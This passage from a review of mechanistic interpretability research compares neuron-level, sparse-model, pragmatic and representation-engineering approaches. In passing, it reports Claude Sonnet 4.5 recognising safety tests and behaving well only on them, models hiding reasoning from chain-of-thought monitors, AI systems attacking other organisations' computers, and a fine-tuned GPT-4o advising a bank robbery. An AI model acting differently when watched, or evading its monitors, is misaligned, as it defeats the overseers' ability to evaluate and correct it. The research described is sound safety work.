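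The most important disagreement is about whether better methods would make explanations of general reasoning as clear as those of narrow tasks. If contrast pairs are the main problem, there may be a general mechanism that researchers haven't found yet. But if models reason with many partial rules, better methods will find more of those rules rather than a general mechanism.

One experiment could test most of the explanations. Researchers would choose a single operation, such as applying two stated rules in order, and write problems that use it about many subjects. Each problem would have two versions, one in a fixed template with a one-token answer and one in free wording with a written answer. The researchers would use the template problems about half the subjects to work out how the model performs the operation, then test the predictions of that account on all the other problems. They would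 repeat this in models of several sizes with the same architecture and training data, and compare the results with those for other tasks drawn at random from a long list.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Missing contrast pairs and answer tokens | The explanation holds for new subjects in the template but not in free wording |
| Self-repair | Joint ablations find the same components in both versions, while single ablations miss them in free wording |
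| Scale | The explanation gets worse as the models get larger |
| Non-uniqueness | Repeated searches find equally accurate circuits that make different predictions about new interventions |
| Partial rules | The explanation fails for new subjects even in the template |
| Selection | Randomly chosen narrow tasks yield explanations no clearer than those for general tasks |

Researchers could test partial rules with fewer resources by using Li and Webb's small networks, because some represent a word's role and others answer well while barely using roles. Without knowing which networks were which, the researchers could try to explain both kinds using the same prompts and methods. If their explanations were consistently better for the networks that use roles, the difference would have to come from what the networks had learned, since the task format would be identical.

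## Attempts to explain more of the model

Researchers have responded to the gap in several ways before learning what causes it. Some have gone back to describing single neurons instead of learned features. Others train new models that are simpler inside. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now prioritize partial descriptions that help with safety work. A few critics think the field was misguided from the start.

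### Superposition

Explaining a whole model requires units that people can describe. Many individual neurons are unsuitable because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and unrelated concepts share some of them.

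*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With three neurons, this represents no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. However, the concepts can interfere with each other. If "cat" and "chair" are active at once, all three neurons are on, so "bread" seems to be present too. The scheme therefore works best if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

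In a model like this, one neuron's activity reveals very little, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to separate the concepts. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose two neurons have activities (1, 1) for one concept and (1, −1) for another. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet there are only as many concepts as neurons. Adding their activities isolates the first concept and subtracting them isolates the second, with no interference.

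### Neurons that may already be readable

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without the second network. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped propose the superposition account that he now rejects.

Cammarata starts with InceptionV1, an image model in which a well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects the V shape they have in common. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that the original model had learned poorly in its deep layers, and that weak tools made its neurons look harder to interpret than they were.

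He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to ones it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

The positive and negative ends of a neuron's range are called its poles. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2–4%.

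In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, because they are for different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Much of the increase therefore comes from better tools or a different standard, rather than from newer models.

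The standard is hard to define. A neuron that responds mainly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one could count these responses as one function or several. Cammarata says his estimate depends on such choices and warns against relying on it too heavily.

Some of the most enthusiastic praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees, while many interpretability researchers were more restrained. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire.

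### Testing the neuron descriptions

In November 2026, Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are sparse, have few roles and behave as their descriptions predict:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run | The model's loss rose by 2.9% |
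| Trace what activates a neuron and what uses its output, then group similar cases into modes | Most neurons had one mode, or one with nearly all the causal effect |
| Give a judge model the neuron's description and ask whether a passage activates it | 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text |
| Replace an ablated neuron's activity with values predicted from its description | Recovered 73% of the damage that the test could restore |
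| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activity than on any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If it rose by 2.9%, from 2 to 2.058, the probability of the correct token would fall by about 6% on a typical token. That is a small drop for removing so many activations, but average loss could change little even if reasoning were damaged, because only some tokens in ordinary text depend on reasoning. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring reasoning with a class of activations they call "double-negative", which suggests that the ablation did damage it.

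The test behind the 95% figure is also easier than it sounds. One of the neurons responds to Colorado, and a judge can tell a passage about Colorado from a random one by its subject alone. Using passages about Utah instead of random ones would test the description better. The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it measures whether the predicted activity can serve the same function in the model as the neuron's actual activity, but it applies only where the neuron is highly active.

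Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits of neurons. If this holds generally, researchers could avoid the reconstruction errors that sparse autoencoders introduce.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that readable neurons can guarantee a complete picture of a model. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might also form part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. A description based on ordinary text can be accurate and still omit what a neuron does in rare combinations with others, and those combinations may matter most for safety.

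testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related concern about the prompts behind Goodfire's results. The post asks whether the descriptions would still work on novel patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and whether they predict more about its behaviour than simply reading the prompt would. One proposed test gives the model observations from a randomly generated environment and asks it to predict the next one. No neuron could have learned that environment's rules in training, so an explanation would have to cover how the model infers them.

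Neither Goodfire work presents an explanation of multi-step reasoning among its main results. Tigges and colleagues include two circuit case studies, but these concern how a model distinguishes the different meanings of a neuron. Cammarata expects understanding to accumulate as more neurons are explained, because each explanation constrains the explanations of neighbouring neurons. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

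One reason for caution is that the labels Nikankin and colleagues gave to neurons involved in arithmetic didn't predict which problems the model would get wrong. A list of neuron descriptions also doesn't explain how the neurons active in one step of a multi-step problem lead to those active in the next. Readable neurons would still make this easier to study, since researchers could trace influence between neurons whose roles they already knew.

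### Training models with fewer connections

Developers can train models with simpler circuits instead of looking for better units in existing models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

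The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used mean ablation to search for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

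The units here are much smaller than attention heads or MLP layers. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that carries one number, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark, one for whether it is a quotation mark and one for which type. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

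A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with none of its parts removed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

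The explanation of the bracket circuit predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. A third circuit comes closer to reasoning. Which operation can follow a variable depends on whether the program created it as a set or a string, so the model has to retrieve its type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defined it. A second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The explanation of this two-step retrieval is rougher than those of the other two circuits.

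Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. Later work has tried to explain the weights more systematically. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanations, far more than in dense models. One weight can still contribute differently to several circuits.

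The main drawback is reduced capability. With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. So far, this approach has produced clear circuits in models that can't do much general reasoning, so it is still unknown whether that reasoning would also be clear.

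One way around this limitation is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Researchers could then study a computation in the sparse model and apply what they find to the dense one, though the explanation would be only as accurate as the translation. These results are preliminary.

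### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it is disappointed with the field's progress on that goal, including its own. It also notes that most existing techniques work poorly with complex environments, agents and long chains of thought, all of which are common in general reasoning. The team sees progress on models designed to be interpretable but no sign that the techniques for building them will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

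The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the real problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

The main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. This made the tests useful again, even though the researchers didn't know how the model recognises a test. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

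Google DeepMind credits proxy tasks with changing its view of sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but didn't know how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. The prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

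A proxy task can also be misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching only models that write that they are about to lie. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, readers disagree about whether many modest improvements can reduce the risks from AI enough or safety requires a more fundamental advance.

Cammarata has a different objection to studying only the parts that matter for safety. He argues that understanding the whole network may be easier, because concepts such as deception are probably made of smaller parts that researchers wouldn't know to look for. The Google DeepMind team doesn't rule out that ambitious work will succeed, but considers it one of several bets and thinks most additional researchers would achieve more with proxy tasks.

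### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says the team historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the preceding year, the team shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and began to describe models at other levels of abstraction. The J-space is one such description, since it identifies concepts without specifying all the components that process them.

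One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants methods that detect problems directly from a model's activations. Another reason is a series of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other organisations' computers, after which investigators wanted to know what had led the model to act.

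These reasons make it more important to explain silent reasoning, but the team's short deadlines favour answers that are far from an explanation. A monitor that reliably detects that a model is hiding something can be useful even if nobody knows how the model worked out what to hide. But without that knowledge, it's harder to predict when the monitor will fail.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

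Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should assume the attempt to explain models from their components will fail. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years.

Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect AI models, which are also complex systems, to be similar. They add that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could understand. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so they argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to omit almost everything. It would omit unusual cases first, and the risks are often in those cases.

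Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommending reduced investment. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. The circuit study of Chinchilla took months, and its result held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

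The argument about length is the weakest of these. An explanation of one decision can be short even if an explanation of the whole model is very long, and nobody has to hold all of it in mind at once. Goodfire used AI agents to write its neuron descriptions, and similar agents could search them. The argument about unusual cases is stronger. The circuit for choosing a name missed most of GPT-2 small's errors, and Nanda's worry about rare combinations of neurons is similar. The BERT result is also a reason to test Goodfire's descriptions on very different text.

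The claim about returns needs qualifying. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported a useful result from sparse autoencoders. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. The researchers found a "misaligned persona" feature that became more active in models with this problem. Steering towards the feature increased the bad behaviour, and steering away reduced it. The correction of Sonnet 4.5's safety tests was another practical success.

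However, both results used directions in the activations rather than circuits, and Hendrycks and Hiscott support work of that kind. They prefer representation engineering, which identifies broad patterns of activity and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. The two results are evidence that studying a model's internals can be useful, but not that explaining its components will be.

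### What each side would count as success

The participants disagree partly because they want different things:

| Position | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Cammarata; Tigges and colleagues | Understanding a model through its own neurons and their interactions, without a second network |
| Gao and colleagues | Complete circuits, down to single weights, in sparse models that are capable themselves or can explain dense ones |
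| Google DeepMind | Progress on a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem |
| Lindsey | Detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and finding its cause |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Measuring and controlling broad properties such as honesty, without explaining the components |

The Sonnet 4.5 vector meets or nearly meets the last three standards, although it explains almost nothing about how the model recognises a test. The bracket circuit meets the second standard, at least in a small model, but has no practical use.

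The standards overlap where a claim about a mechanism leads to a prediction that could be wrong. Google DeepMind accepts such predictions as proxy tasks and gives inputs designed to fool a model as an example. The long nested lists were this kind of test. An equivalent test for general reasoning would be to predict which new problems a model will get wrong, and why, from an account of how it combines several steps.
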